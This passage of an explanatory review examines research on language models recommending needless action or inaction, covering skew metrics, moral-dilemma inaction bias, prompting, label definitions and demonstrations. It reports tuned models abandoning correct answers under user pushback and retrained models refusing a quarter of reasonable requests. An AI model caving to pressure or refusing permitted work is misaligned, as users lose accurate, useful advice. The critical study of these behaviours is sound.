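Tool calls and factual questions are some distance from advice. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, came closer by asking seven tuned models for two recommendations about each of ten scenarios. One question asked how strongly the model would recommend an action, such as trying an intermediate recipe for dinner guests. The other asked how strongly it would recommend the alternative, such as keeping to simpler recipes. Both answers ran from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined them as

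skew = action score − (100 − inaction score)

Six of the seven models had a negative skew, from −13.2 for GLM-4.5-Air to −69.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. The seventh, Mistral Large, had a skew of +5.5. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the negative values as caution about acting.

The skew formula can't show whether a model leans towards acting. It simplifies to the action score plus the inaction score minus 100, so swapping the two scores doesn't change the result. A model that gives 70 to acting and 20 to the alternative has a skew of −10, and so does a model that gives 20 to acting and 70 to the alternative. A negative skew means only that the two scores add up to less than 100. Llama's scores added up to about 30 on average, so it tended to score both options low. Measuring a lean towards acting would require subtracting one score from the other and comparing the difference with a reference standard.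 Some of the "inaction" options also involve doing something, such as studying bicycle lanes further before approving them.

The study compared base and tuned models using probability estimates instead of recommendations. Models estimated the chance that a plan would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail, and the researchers applied the same formula to these estimates. The formula has the same weakness here. GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing. This produces a skew of −8, which counts as pessimistic, although the model rated passing much more likely than failing.

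From the base to the tuned version, the skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. However, some base models often failed to give a usable answer. The two Llama-3.1 base models gave one only about 60% of the time, and Mistral's base model only 11%. The tuned versions also combine every later stage of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reward training. The opposite shifts in Qwen and Llama are still a reason not to generalise from one model family.

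Research on moral dilemmas gives clearer evidence about inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule and the better overall outcome favoured different choices, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" rather than "yes", so rewording a question could change their advice.

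*OMIT the Action*, a follow-up by Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), tests whether models favour inaction by giving them paired versions of the same situation. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model must decide whether to give it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless someone objects, and the model must decide whether to object. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so it is favouring inaction rather than either outcome. Across 218 such pairs, eight models did this in 6% to 55% of cases.

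Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only cases on which AI personas representing different moral theories disagreed. The average was about 17% in random samples from the wider pool, compared with 30% in the selected cases. The test can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", since "no" always means leaving things alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned the other way, choosing to intervene in both versions of 23% of the pairs and choosing inaction in both versions of only 6%.

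Cheung and colleagues attribute their models' biases to tuning for use as chatbots. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. If they are right, tuning for chatbot use made Llama 3.1 less willing to recommend action in moral dilemmas. To cause needless tutor calls, tuning would have to make a model more willing to recommend action. But Meta tuned the chatbot on both example answers and preferences, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

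The results can differ in direction without contradicting each other. Many moral dilemmas ask whether to harm someone for a greater benefit, and the people who write or rate answers may well prefer an assistant that declines. A tutor call appears harmless, so the same people may prefer an assistant that offers it. Reward training strengthens whichever preference the raters have, and example answers could have much the same effect.

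### Separating example tuning from reward training

Only *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested models after example tuning but before reward training. It covered 13 model versions from five families, but only two families, OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, included a version at that stage. Tülu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base model. In both families, the next stage was direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues.

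In this part of the study, after the model answered a question correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. On one widely used set of questions, the base models abandoned at most 20% of their answers at nearly every level of certainty, and almost none of the answers they were most certain of. Wherever the researchers could compare a tuned version with its base model, the tuned version abandoned its answers more often. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of.

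In Tülu-3, this behaviour was already present after example tuning. It was more common in that version than in any other in the family, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo-2, it was stronger after preference training than after example tuning, and stronger again in the final version. Both families used the same method of preference training, and it isn't possible to tell from the study which part of their recipes led to the opposite results.

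The evidence that example tuning introduced the habit of giving way comes only from Tülu-3, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter after the objection and could not be scored. Example tuning may also pass on the effects of another model's reward training. If developers take their example answers from an assistant that has learned to give way, the new model can learn to do the same before any rater has compared its answers.

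A tuned model is more likely than its base model to abandon correct advice to take no action when the adviser replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". This could lead to needless recommendations later in a conversation, but it can't explain those in the model's first answer.

The available comparisons of first answers are only between base models and fully tuned ones. One tuned model made slightly fewer needless tool calls than its base model. In another model, a stronger preference for inaction in moral dilemmas was attributed to tuning. Both results count against the idea that reward training generally makes models too ready to act. They don't rule out that it does so in particular models, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a plausible example.

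The cause of GPT-4o's excess in the student audit is harder to settle because OpenAI has not released the model's base or intermediate versions. Researchers could run the three-version test on student records with Tülu-3 or OLMo-2, whose developers have released every stage. That would show how reward training changed recommendations in those two families. But the two had opposite results on objections, which is a reason not to assume that GPT-4o followed either pattern.

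## What instructions and label definitions change

A developer can change the prompt without knowing which stage of training made a model recommend too much. The change can be anything from a general request for accuracy to an exact statement of when each answer applies. For the student with an average mark of 68, a college might add one of these:

| Kind of change | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Request for accuracy | "Make sure your recommendation is accurate." |
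| Reasoning instruction | "Compare her with similar students and think through what each action would do." |
| Permission to decline | "You may answer that none of these actions is justified." |
| Wording tied to evidence | "Recommend an action firmly only if the record gives strong reasons for it." |
| Criteria for each answer | "Choose 'no action' for a mark of at least 60 with work no more than three days late." |
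| An extra answer | "Choose 'evidence insufficient' if she has marks for fewer than two assignments." |

Vaguer instructions leave the model to decide what counts as a good reason to act, which is the judgement it was getting wrong. More specific instructions have generally done better in tests, but several of those tests could not show whether the model had become better at distinguishing cases with a good reason to act from cases without one.

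### Asking for accuracy

Asking a model to be accurate can make it more likely to draw broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from 10 models and checked whether they drew broader conclusions than the originals. Compared with a plain request for a summary, a prompt that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by about 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).

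That figure combines three kinds of broadening. A summary might turn a result about a specific group into a claim about people in general, put a past result into the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for certain heart patients, and the summary said the diet should be considered as a preferred approach.

Only this third kind is advice. Peters and Chin-Yee give separate counts of it for four older models, and they tried all their prompts on two of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Together the two models wrote 400 summaries with each prompt:

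| Prompt | Summaries that added a recommendation | Summaries that removed one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8 | 11 |
| "Work on this problem step by step" | 4 | 15 |
| Avoid inaccuracies | 17 | 13 |

With the plain request, the models removed recommendations slightly more often than they added them. The accuracy prompt doubled the number added to 17, but that is only about 4% of the summaries, and the increase could be due to chance. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that models overstate findings than that they invent recommendations. It compared each summary with the original text but did not assess the evidence behind that text, so some added recommendations may have been justified.

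The newer models differed in how they responded to the accuracy prompt. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. With the prompt, the number of summaries containing one rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they have not tested this. A simpler problem is that the instruction doesn't cover how broad a claim can be. A model could follow it exactly and still treat "patients benefit from this drug" as accurate. Similarly, a college that asks for an accurate recommendation has not told the model that calling a student with a mark of 68 would be a mistake.

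### Telling the model how to reason

The step-by-step prompt did not significantly change how often summaries contained broad conclusions. More detailed reasoning instructions had a clearer effect on medical advice. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, gave 10 ChatGPT models 45 symptom descriptions that patients had posted online. Two physicians agreed that 13 of the patients could look after themselves, 30 should see a doctor and 2 needed emergency care. Each model answered every case ten times with each of three prompts.

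The default prompt described the three answers, and the model had to choose one. With the "recognition-primed" prompt, based on research into how experts make quick decisions, the model had to look for a familiar case, recall the usual decision, imagine carrying it out and change it if it would not work. With the "data-frame" prompt, the model had to form an interpretation, look for facts that did not fit it and consider alternatives.

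Overall accuracy rose from 63.3% with the default prompt to 67.6% with the recognition-primed prompt and 66.7% with the data-frame prompt. Most of the gain came from patients who needed no professional care. The models correctly recommended self-care for these patients in 13.4% of runs with the default prompt, and in 29.8% and 24.6% with the other two, respectively. If seeing a doctor or going to hospital counts as action, the false-recommendation rate for these patients fell from 86.6% to 70.2% and 75.4%.

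The average hides large differences between models. The table compares the default prompt with the recognition-primed one.

| Model | Self-care cases correct, default | Self-care cases correct, new prompt | See-a-doctor cases correct, default | See-a-doctor cases correct, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 16.2% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 43.8% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| o4 mini | 46.9% | 63.8% | 77.0% | 71.7% |
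| GPT-5.1 Instant | 5.4% | 33.1% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0% | 3.1% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 0% | 71.0% | 73.0% |

GPT-4.1 changed the most. With the new prompt, it recommended self-care in 43.8% of runs for patients who could look after themselves, and in at most 16.7% of runs for patients who should have seen a doctor. A model that recommended self-care more often at random would have done so equally in both groups, so GPT-4.1 had some ability to tell them apart. With the default prompt, it never recommended self-care to patients who could look after themselves, so we can't estimate how well it could tell the groups apart before. The new prompt may have improved its judgement, or it may only have made the model less likely to send people to a doctor, revealing an ability it already had.

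Overall accuracy can rise without any improvement in self-care recommendations. GPT-4.1 mini had the largest accuracy gain in the study, from 49.8% to 62.4% with the data-frame prompt, but it still never recommended self-care in the 13 cases that called for it. Its gain came entirely from patients who should have seen a doctor, probably because it sent fewer of them to an emergency department.

Unlike the default prompt, the new prompts also made the models write an analysis before answering. This might explain some of the improvement in models that do not normally reason first, but it explains less of the improvement in o3 and o4 mini, which do. A prompt that asked for an analysis without explaining how to do it would have helped to separate the effect of writing an analysis from the effect of that explanation.

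Neither new prompt helped GPT-5.2 much. It was the newest model tested, and it almost never recommended self-care with any prompt. Kopka and Feufel suspect that this version tends more strongly to recommend professional care and that prompting does not change this. With only 13 self-care patients and 2 emergencies, the study cannot show that the new prompts are safe. Three models missed an emergency in at least one run with a new prompt, while none did with the default.

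All three prompts included what the researchers call criteria for the answers. The criterion for self-care, however, described only what the patient should do (wait and look at the problem again in a few days), not which symptoms make waiting reasonable. A label with a description can therefore still leave the model to decide when the label applies.

### Permission to decline

Models sometimes recommend something because a user asks them to argue for it. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and to take the generic version instead. The advice makes no sense because the two are the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still wrote the letter for all 50 drugs.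 Llama3-70B refused most often, in 21 cases.

When the prompt told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32, while the two Llama models behaved much as before. The researchers then added an instruction to first recall how the brand and generic names were related. GPT-4 and GPT-4o now each refused 47 requests and correctly explained why. Llama3-70B refused 46 and GPT-4o mini refused 31.

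The smallest model, Llama3-8B, responded differently, and its refusals without a correct explanation rose from 1 to 33. Counting refusals alone would make this look like a large improvement, but the model may only have become more willing to refuse.

All 50 requests deserved a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. The correct explanations from GPT-4 and GPT-4o are good evidence that these models had detected the problem. Testing the same prompts on reasonable requests would have shown whether the prompts also caused needless refusals.

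They did run a check of this kind on two models they had retrained, GPT-4o mini and Llama3-8B. The training data was 300 examples of larger models responding to these illogical requests with the combined prompt. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. Both models also refused more illogical requests about singers, writers or places, and their scores on general knowledge tests barely changed.

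The retrained models then received 20 reasonable requests, including some based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals, but refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests is a serious drawback. The models may have refused too often because all their training examples came from requests that a model should refuse. Twenty requests are too few to measure the refusal rate precisely.

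In the student audit, "no action" was already on the list of answers, and Atkinson still found that GPT-4o recommended action far more often than the rule called for. Reminding the model that it may choose "no action" might help a little, but the model would still have to work out when that answer was right.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Some recommendations are reasonable but too firm. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) found that a more specific instruction reduced this problem in GPT-5.2. The researchers took 59 recommendations from four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps, and wrote a short patient case for each. The guidelines rate the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence for it. Three experts judged whether the model's advice agreed with the guideline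 and whether its wording was suitably firm.

When a general prompt asked for the most appropriate management under current guidelines, the model's advice agreed with the guideline in 54 of the 59 cases, but its wording was suitable in only 44. The wording was suitable for 38 of 44 strong recommendations but only 5 of 15 weak ones. (These two counts add up to 43, so one of the published figures must be slightly wrong.) Typically, the model wrote that a doctor "should" do something that the guideline only suggested.

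The second prompt told the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to adjust its wording to match. The number of cases with suitable wording rose from 44 to 56. The number that agreed with the guidelines rose from 54 to 57, which could be chance.

The improvement seems to come from more than general caution. If the model had softened all its advice equally, it would have understated the 44 strong recommendations. Only three answers were still unsuitable, so at least 41 of the strong recommendations and 12 of the weak ones must have been worded suitably. This assumes the experts marked down advice that was too soft as well as advice that was too firm. Their definition of suitable wording implies that they did, but all the paper's examples are of advice that was too firm.

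The prompt did not include the guidelines' ratings, so the model had to know them, look them up or guess them from the case. Nobody has rated the evidence for calling a student with a mark of 68, so the same instruction might well help less in her case. The researchers asked each question only once, and the new prompt asked for exactly the quality that the experts were scoring. Because every case came from a guideline recommendation, the researchers did not test whether the model would make a recommendation when none was needed.

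### Writing a definition of "no action"

A label definition can supply what these instructions leave out. A weak definition for the college might be:

*Choose "no action" if the student is doing well.*

A stronger one would replace "doing well" with facts from the record:

*If the student has marks for fewer than two assignments, choose "evidence insufficient". Otherwise, choose "no action" if the average mark is at least 60, work arrives no more than three days late on average, and the student has not asked for help. In all other cases, choose one of the four actions. The general benefits of contact are not a reason to act.*

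The weak definition depends on what the reader thinks "doing well" means. A strict reader might expect a mark of at least 70 and no late work, while a generous reader might accept any mark of 40 or more. The table shows how each reader would label six students who have not asked for help. All but the last have marks for at least two assignments.

| Record | Weak definition, strict reader | Weak definition, generous reader | Strong definition |
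|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 68, one day late | Action | No action | No action |
| Mark 61, three days late | Action | No action | No action |
| Mark 59, on time | Action | No action | Action |
| Mark 72, six days late | Action | No action | Action |
| Mark 45, two days late | Action | No action | Action |
| Mark 74, on time, one assignment marked | No action | No action | Evidence insufficient |

If the college switched from the weak definition to the strong one, a model that had interpreted the weak definition strictly would stop recommending action for the first two students, while a model that had interpreted it generously would start recommending action for the third, fourth and fifth. The strong definition can therefore increase or reduce the number of recommendations, depending on how the model had interpreted the weak one.

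The last sentence of the strong definition is there because the original justification for the tutor call was that early contact builds confidence. That could justify calling any student, so it isn't a reason to call this one in particular.

Exact limits can treat similar students differently. A student with 59 gets some action while a student with 60 gets none, although their needs are probably almost the same. Setting the limits also involves deciding how bad it is to miss someone. A college that cares more about missing a struggling student than about staff time could raise the 60 to 65, which would produce more needless calls and fewer misses.

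Atkinson argues that a model needs labelled examples to learn which cases the rule covers. A written definition can also provide that information, since the rule is itself written down. But if the college then scores the model against the same rule, a high score shows only that the model can follow it. To find out whether students get better advice, the college would need a separate standard, such as the judgement of tutors who had not seen the definition.

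### How far models follow a definition

Two studies have tested definitions closely, though both asked models to label text rather than give advice. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on messages from five collections, including game chats, news comments and social media posts. Each collection had its own definition of what counted as toxic, hateful or offensive. The models first labelled the messages with no definition, then with the correct definition, and then with definitions from other collections.

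The correct definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%, but it changed 11.3% of the labels. Without a definition, the models mislabelled 197 out of every 1,000 messages. These figures imply that the correct definition fixed about 65 of those mistakes, or one in three, and introduced about 48 new ones.

The paper's own figure for repaired mistakes, 34.8%, is close to this, but it pools every prompt with added material, including prompts with examples and prompts with the wrong definition. Mistakes made with high confidence were the hardest to repair. The added material corrected 20.8% of mistakes made with confidence above 90%, compared with 51.8% of those made with confidence between 60% and 70%.

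The correct definition seems to have improved discrimination little, if at all. The chance that a toxic message scores higher than a harmless one averaged 86.8% without a definition and 86.4% with the correct one. The decrease came from a large fall in one small model, Mistral-7B, while the other eight models improved by less than half a percentage point on average. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from a better threshold.

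Casanova and colleagues found that the threshold for labeling a message toxic shifted more clearly when they supplied the wrong definition. Narrow definitions, which covered only attacks on people's identity, made the models label fewer messages as toxic, and broad definitions made them label more.

| Definition supplied | Shift in toxic labels, compared with the correct definition | Accuracy | Average confidence |
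|---|---|---|---|
| Correct definition | – | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech on Twitter (narrow) | −12.1% | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech in Fox News comments (narrow) | −7.2% | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| General toxicity (broad) | +8.8% | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Toxicity in gaming (broad) | +13.1% | 76.4% | 88.5% |

The models' confidence was not useful for detecting a wrong definition. It averaged 87.0% with no definition and stayed between 85% and 91% with every definition tested. Casanova and colleagues point out that the models may have been reporting their confidence under the instructions they were given, so these figures don't necessarily mean they failed to detect a problem. If someone at the college typed 80 instead of 60 in the definition of "no action", the model could recommend action for most of the students with just as much confidence.

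One of the wrong definitions seems to have done slightly better than the correct one, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers tested each wrong definition only on collections other than the one it came from, so the Fox News definition was not tested on Fox News comments, which were among the hardest to label. On those comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with the gaming definition to 78.4% with the Twitter one.

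In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez recommend asking a model to explain a concept in its own words before using it to label. Models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to label more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections). A college could ask the model when a student needs no action. If it describes someone with excellent marks and no late work, it will probably recommend too many calls for students with marks in the 60s. The researchers also advise trying several reasonable wordings of a definition to see how much the labels change.

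Definitions can help much more when the model does not already know the concept. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used as prompts three codebooks, the instructions researchers write for people who label text. One defined when a message counts as a promise, and the other two defined levels of strategic thinking, a technical idea from game theory.

The table gives GPT-5.4's agreement with human labels. The full instructions contain the definitions and the background to the experiment, but no solved examples.

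| Task | One-line description | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| Strategic thinking, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% |
| Strategic thinking, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% |

The full instructions made no significant difference to agreement on promises, an everyday idea, but raised it by more than 30 percentage points on both technical tasks. The study's main figure, 82% to 88% agreement, is for GPT-5.4 with the codebooks' solved examples added. Even with those examples, the two smaller models reached only 68% and 71% on the hardest task. The researchers kept only messages that two people had labelled the same way, so the test left out many of the borderline cases where a definition matters most.

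The levels of strategic thinking are ordered, so a model might rank the messages well and still put the boundaries between levels in the wrong places. The large gains in agreement could therefore come from learning where the boundaries belong, without any improvement in the ranking.

Other common prompting advice made little difference. With the full instructions, telling the model that it was an expert in the field never had a significant effect by itself, and changing the layout had almost none. Adding explanation to the definitions did not significantly change GPT-5.4's results either. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason was an unreliable substitute for definitions. With the one-line descriptions, reasoning raised agreement by 19.7 points on the coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 points on the voting game. With the full instructions, it had no significant effect on any task.

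Part of this should carry over to advice. A model choosing from a fixed list of actions is in effect labelling a record, so a definition, good or bad, will probably change how often it recommends action. "Needs no action" is an everyday idea, like a promise, so a vague definition of it may add little to what the model already assumes. The limits of 60 marks and three days are closer to the technical tasks, because the model cannot know them unless it is told.

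The sizes of the effects in the labelling tests may not carry over to advice. Whether a message meets a given definition of toxicity doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, but whether a student needs a call depends on what the call would achieve. An adviser may also push for a particular answer, which nobody did in the labelling tests. A model writing free-form advice could agree that no action is needed and then suggest a call anyway.

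### An "evidence insufficient" answer

Some records contain too little information to label reliably under any definition. Casanova and colleagues found this with very short messages, many of them single words from game chats such as "noob" or "bot". Whether these were toxic depended on the rest of the conversation, which the models could not see, and extra instructions or examples corrected relatively few of the mistakes. The models had to choose one of two labels, although there was often no way to tell which was right.

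An extra answer is useful only if it leads to something, such as a question to the student. Suppose that the college can send her a short message that costs k and reveals whether she needs a call. As before, p is the probability that she needs one, b is the benefit of a needed call and c is the cost of a needless one. On average, asking first is worth

p × b − k

Asking first is better than calling at once when k < (1 − p) × c, and better than doing nothing when k < p × b. With b = 4, c = 1 and k = 0.2, asking first is the best choice if the probability of need is between 5% and 80%. If the message is almost as burdensome as a call, say k = 0.9, asking is never the best choice. The calculation assumes that the student answers honestly and that the delay does no harm.

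A small doubt is therefore not enough to justify "evidence insufficient". If the student with a mark of 68 had a 3% chance of needing a call, the college should leave her alone. A prompt can clarify when the label applies by naming the missing facts that matter, as the strong definition does with the number of marked assignments. Without such a rule, a model may use the label too often or fail to use it when it applies, as GPT-4o did with the middle label in the tumour-board audit.

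A tester also has to count the "evidence insufficient" answers, because leaving them out can hide how many people went without a recommendation they needed. Suppose 300 people need action, and the model recommends it for 90, recommends nothing for 10 and answers "evidence insufficient" for the other 200. If the tester leaves out the undecided cases, the miss rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%, but 210 of the 300 people did not get a recommendation. Whether the 200 people in the undecided cases are harmed depends on whether anyone follows them up.

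## What demonstrations change

Unlike a label definition, a demonstration leaves the model to work out why an answer was right. If a college's demonstration gives the record of a student who has a mark of 72 and handed in all her work on time, followed by "no action", the model has to infer which of those facts mattered.

Examples can convey the format of the reply, the permitted answers, how common each answer is, and the rule that links a record to its answer. Format and permitted answers probably matter least for the tutor call, since the prompt already lists "no action". The effects of learning the rule and learning how common each answer is are easy to confuse, because both can reduce needless recommendations. A model that learns the rule will recommend less only to students who don't need help, while one that learns that "no action" is common will recommend less to every student.

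### Label frequency, order and random labels

Early experiments suggested that the frequency and order of the answers in the examples influenced models more than the rule the examples illustrated. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to repeat the most common answer in its examples, and also the answer in the last example. In 2022, Lu and colleagues showed that reordering the same examples could change the results considerably, and Min and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced the answers in the examples with random ones.

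Later work qualified these findings. In *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*, Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023) gave five open models up to 50 solved yes-or-no questions and varied the share of "yes" answers from none to all in 11 steps. With an instruction describing the task, the largest model, Falcon-40B, stayed within 10% of its best score at 10 of the 11 mixtures on general-knowledge questions and at all 11 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Without the instruction, those counts fell to 6 and 8. On tweets with three possible labels, it stayed within 10% of its best score at only 8 of 15 mixtures, even with the instruction.

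However, a model's threshold can shift without much change in its score. In the 1,000-case example, accuracy hardly changed between two cut-offs while the miss rate rose from 31% to 50%. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which larger models followed mislabelled examples even when the labels contradicted what they had learned in training. A single wrong answer among a college's examples could therefore do more harm in a capable model than the random-label result suggests.

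Newer models can also overreact to information about how common an answer is. *Represented but misread* (2026) stated in the prompt how common an answer was, instead of conveying it through examples. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge would shift its log-odds by ln 16 = 2.77 for every text. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After later training, five of the six models overshot the ideal, shifting by 3.67 to 10.93.

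Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance that a student needs action, and the prompt then states that 20% of students do. An ideal judge would lower the estimate to 20%. If the five overreacting models shifted in proportion to the figures above, their estimates would fall to between 0.4% and 14%. A college that truthfully told such a model that most students are fine could therefore miss many who need action.

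### "No action" examples and contrasting pairs

Suppose the college adds three examples of students who submitted their work on time and had marks of 75, 82 and 90, each with the answer "no action". These examples fit several rules. "No action" might apply to marks above 70, to anyone who submits on time, or to everyone. Under either of the last two rules, the model would rightly recommend no action for the student with 68, but it would also recommend no action for a student with a mark of 35 who submits on time.

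The examples might also leave the rule unchanged and only make the model more reluctant to act. Suppose the model puts the chance of needing a call at 65% for the student with 68, who doesn't need one, and at 60% for another student who does. If the examples divide the odds by three for every student, the estimates fall to 38% and 33%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model now calls neither student. It has dropped one needless call and one needed call, and it still ranks the two students in the wrong order.

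Pairs of nearly identical students could do better:

| Record | Answer |
|---|---|
| Mark 66, two days late | No action |
| Mark 66, two days late, has asked for help | Tutor call |
| Mark 62, one day late | No action |
| Mark 62, nine days late | Reminder |
| Mark 61, on time | No action |
| Mark 56, on time | Extra course material |

Half of these answers are "no action", so the set does not imply that action is rare. Only one fact changes within each pair, so that fact must explain the change in the answer. The model can still misjudge how far the examples generalize, for instance by treating a four-day delay as harmless because a one-day delay was.

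Dong and colleagues also wrote their humidifier questions in pairs that differ only in the state of the room, so a model that ignores the room will favour using the humidifier equally in both versions. Training models on the correct answers made them better at telling when to act, though it also shifted their thresholds for acting. A handful of example pairs in a prompt may well have much less effect than this training.

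### Atkinson's arm G

Atkinson tried demonstrations after seeing how often GPT-4o recommended needless action. In arm A, GPT-4o chose an action with the help of retrieved text. For a new arm, G, Atkinson made three changes to this set-up at once. Atkinson added an instruction saying that most students need no intervention and giving criteria for each action. Every request also included solved examples, at least two of them with the answer "no action". Finally, Atkinson lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 0.7 to 0.1.

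| Day | Net over-recommendation, arm A | Net over-recommendation, arm G | Accuracy, arm A | Accuracy, arm G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | +26.8 | −6.7 | 65.4% | 92.6% |
| 28 | −9.0 | −1.6 | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| 56 | +28.2 | −5.6 | 67.2% | 87.8% |
| 112 | +27.5 | −5.8 | 63.4% | 87.6% |

The net error on day 56 shrank to a fifth of its former size, and accuracy rose by more than 20 points. Atkinson concludes that prompting overshoots and that only training on labelled cases gives reliable results, because nobody can calculate in advance where a new prompt will put the model. Nobody could have predicted the −5.6, but a developer with labelled students can measure the remaining error and adjust the prompt, and training a classifier requires labelled students too.

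On day 28, arm A already recommended too little, so the claim that the prompt reversed the direction of the error on every date is wrong. Arm A recommended action for about 29% of students that day, while arm G recommended tutor calls for 32%. If the new prompt had only made GPT-4o more cautious, this share would have fallen, but it rose, and accuracy rose from 65.4% to 93.5%. This is the experiment's best evidence that GPT-4o became better at distinguishing students who needed action from those who did not.

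The criteria for each action may explain much of this high accuracy. They probably resembled Atkinson's scoring rule, and if so, the result shows mainly that GPT-4o can follow a rule it is given. Atkinson also designed arm G after seeing arm A's results, so arm G might be less accurate on a new group of students.

#### What the net figures hide

The reference rates for arms A and G differ. On day 56, the rule calls for action for 29.9% of students in the table that includes arm A and 23.8% in arm G's table. Arm G's columns are labelled "TC", which suggests that they count only tutor calls. This would explain why arm G's reference rates are lower on days 28, 56 and 112, but not why its rate is higher on day 14, at 93.0%.

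If arm G's figures cover only tutor calls, −5.6 is a shortfall in those calls and isn't directly comparable with arm A's +28.2, which covers all actions. But because 87.8% of arm G's answers were correct, its net figure for all actions on day 56 must lie between −12.2 and +6.6 points. Anywhere in that range, the error is much smaller than arm A's.

Taking the net figures as Atkinson describes them, with both covering all actions, the accuracy figures also give limits for the two error rates on day 56:

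| Set-up | False-recommendation rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 40% to 44% | at most 8% |
| Arm G | at most 4% | 24% to 37% |

GPT-4o went from clearly ready to act to clearly reluctant, with its threshold rising from −0.6 or lower to +0.7 or higher. Whether its discrimination (d′) improved that day depends on how often each arm chose the wrong kind of action. If neither arm ever did, d′ rose from 1.6 to 2.0. If each did so for 4% of students, d′ barely changed, from 2.6 to 2.7.

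For some colleges, arm G may be no improvement on day 56. If a missed student counts as much as a needless call, arm A's mistakes per 1,000 students add up to between 282 and 328 units and arm G's to between 56 and 122. But if a missed student counts four times as much, as in the earlier example with b = 4 and c = 1, the ranges are 282 to 397 for arm A and 224 to 389 for arm G, so arm G's range covers almost all of arm A's.

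#### Which change mattered

The experiment can't show what the demonstrations contributed, because the instruction, the criteria and the temperature changed with them. Evidence from other tasks suggests that the instruction mostly moved the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* compared system prompts on safe and unsafe requests. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The average threshold was 0.30 with the first kind of prompt and 0.55 with the second. Differences in d′, which measures how well a model tells safe requests from unsafe ones, were smaller and less consistent. Prompts with concrete conditions also made models readier to refuse, without reliably improving d′.

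Those models could probably identify unsafe requests fairly well without the prompt. GPT-4o had no other source for the college's limits, so criteria gave it more new information. On day 14, it recommended tutor calls in 86.3% of arm G's answers, even though the prompt said that most students need no intervention. If the reference rate of 93.0% for that day is right, GPT-4o followed the criteria, the examples or the records more closely than that statement.

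The lower temperature could also have contributed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that changing the temperature altered both the threshold and discrimination when models answered factual questions. Atkinson planned to run arm A at 0.1, which would have isolated the effect of temperature, but the results do not include that run. Atkinson nevertheless attributes the rise in the LLM judge's score from 0.697 to 0.923 to prompt design alone.

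### Examples of correcting the user

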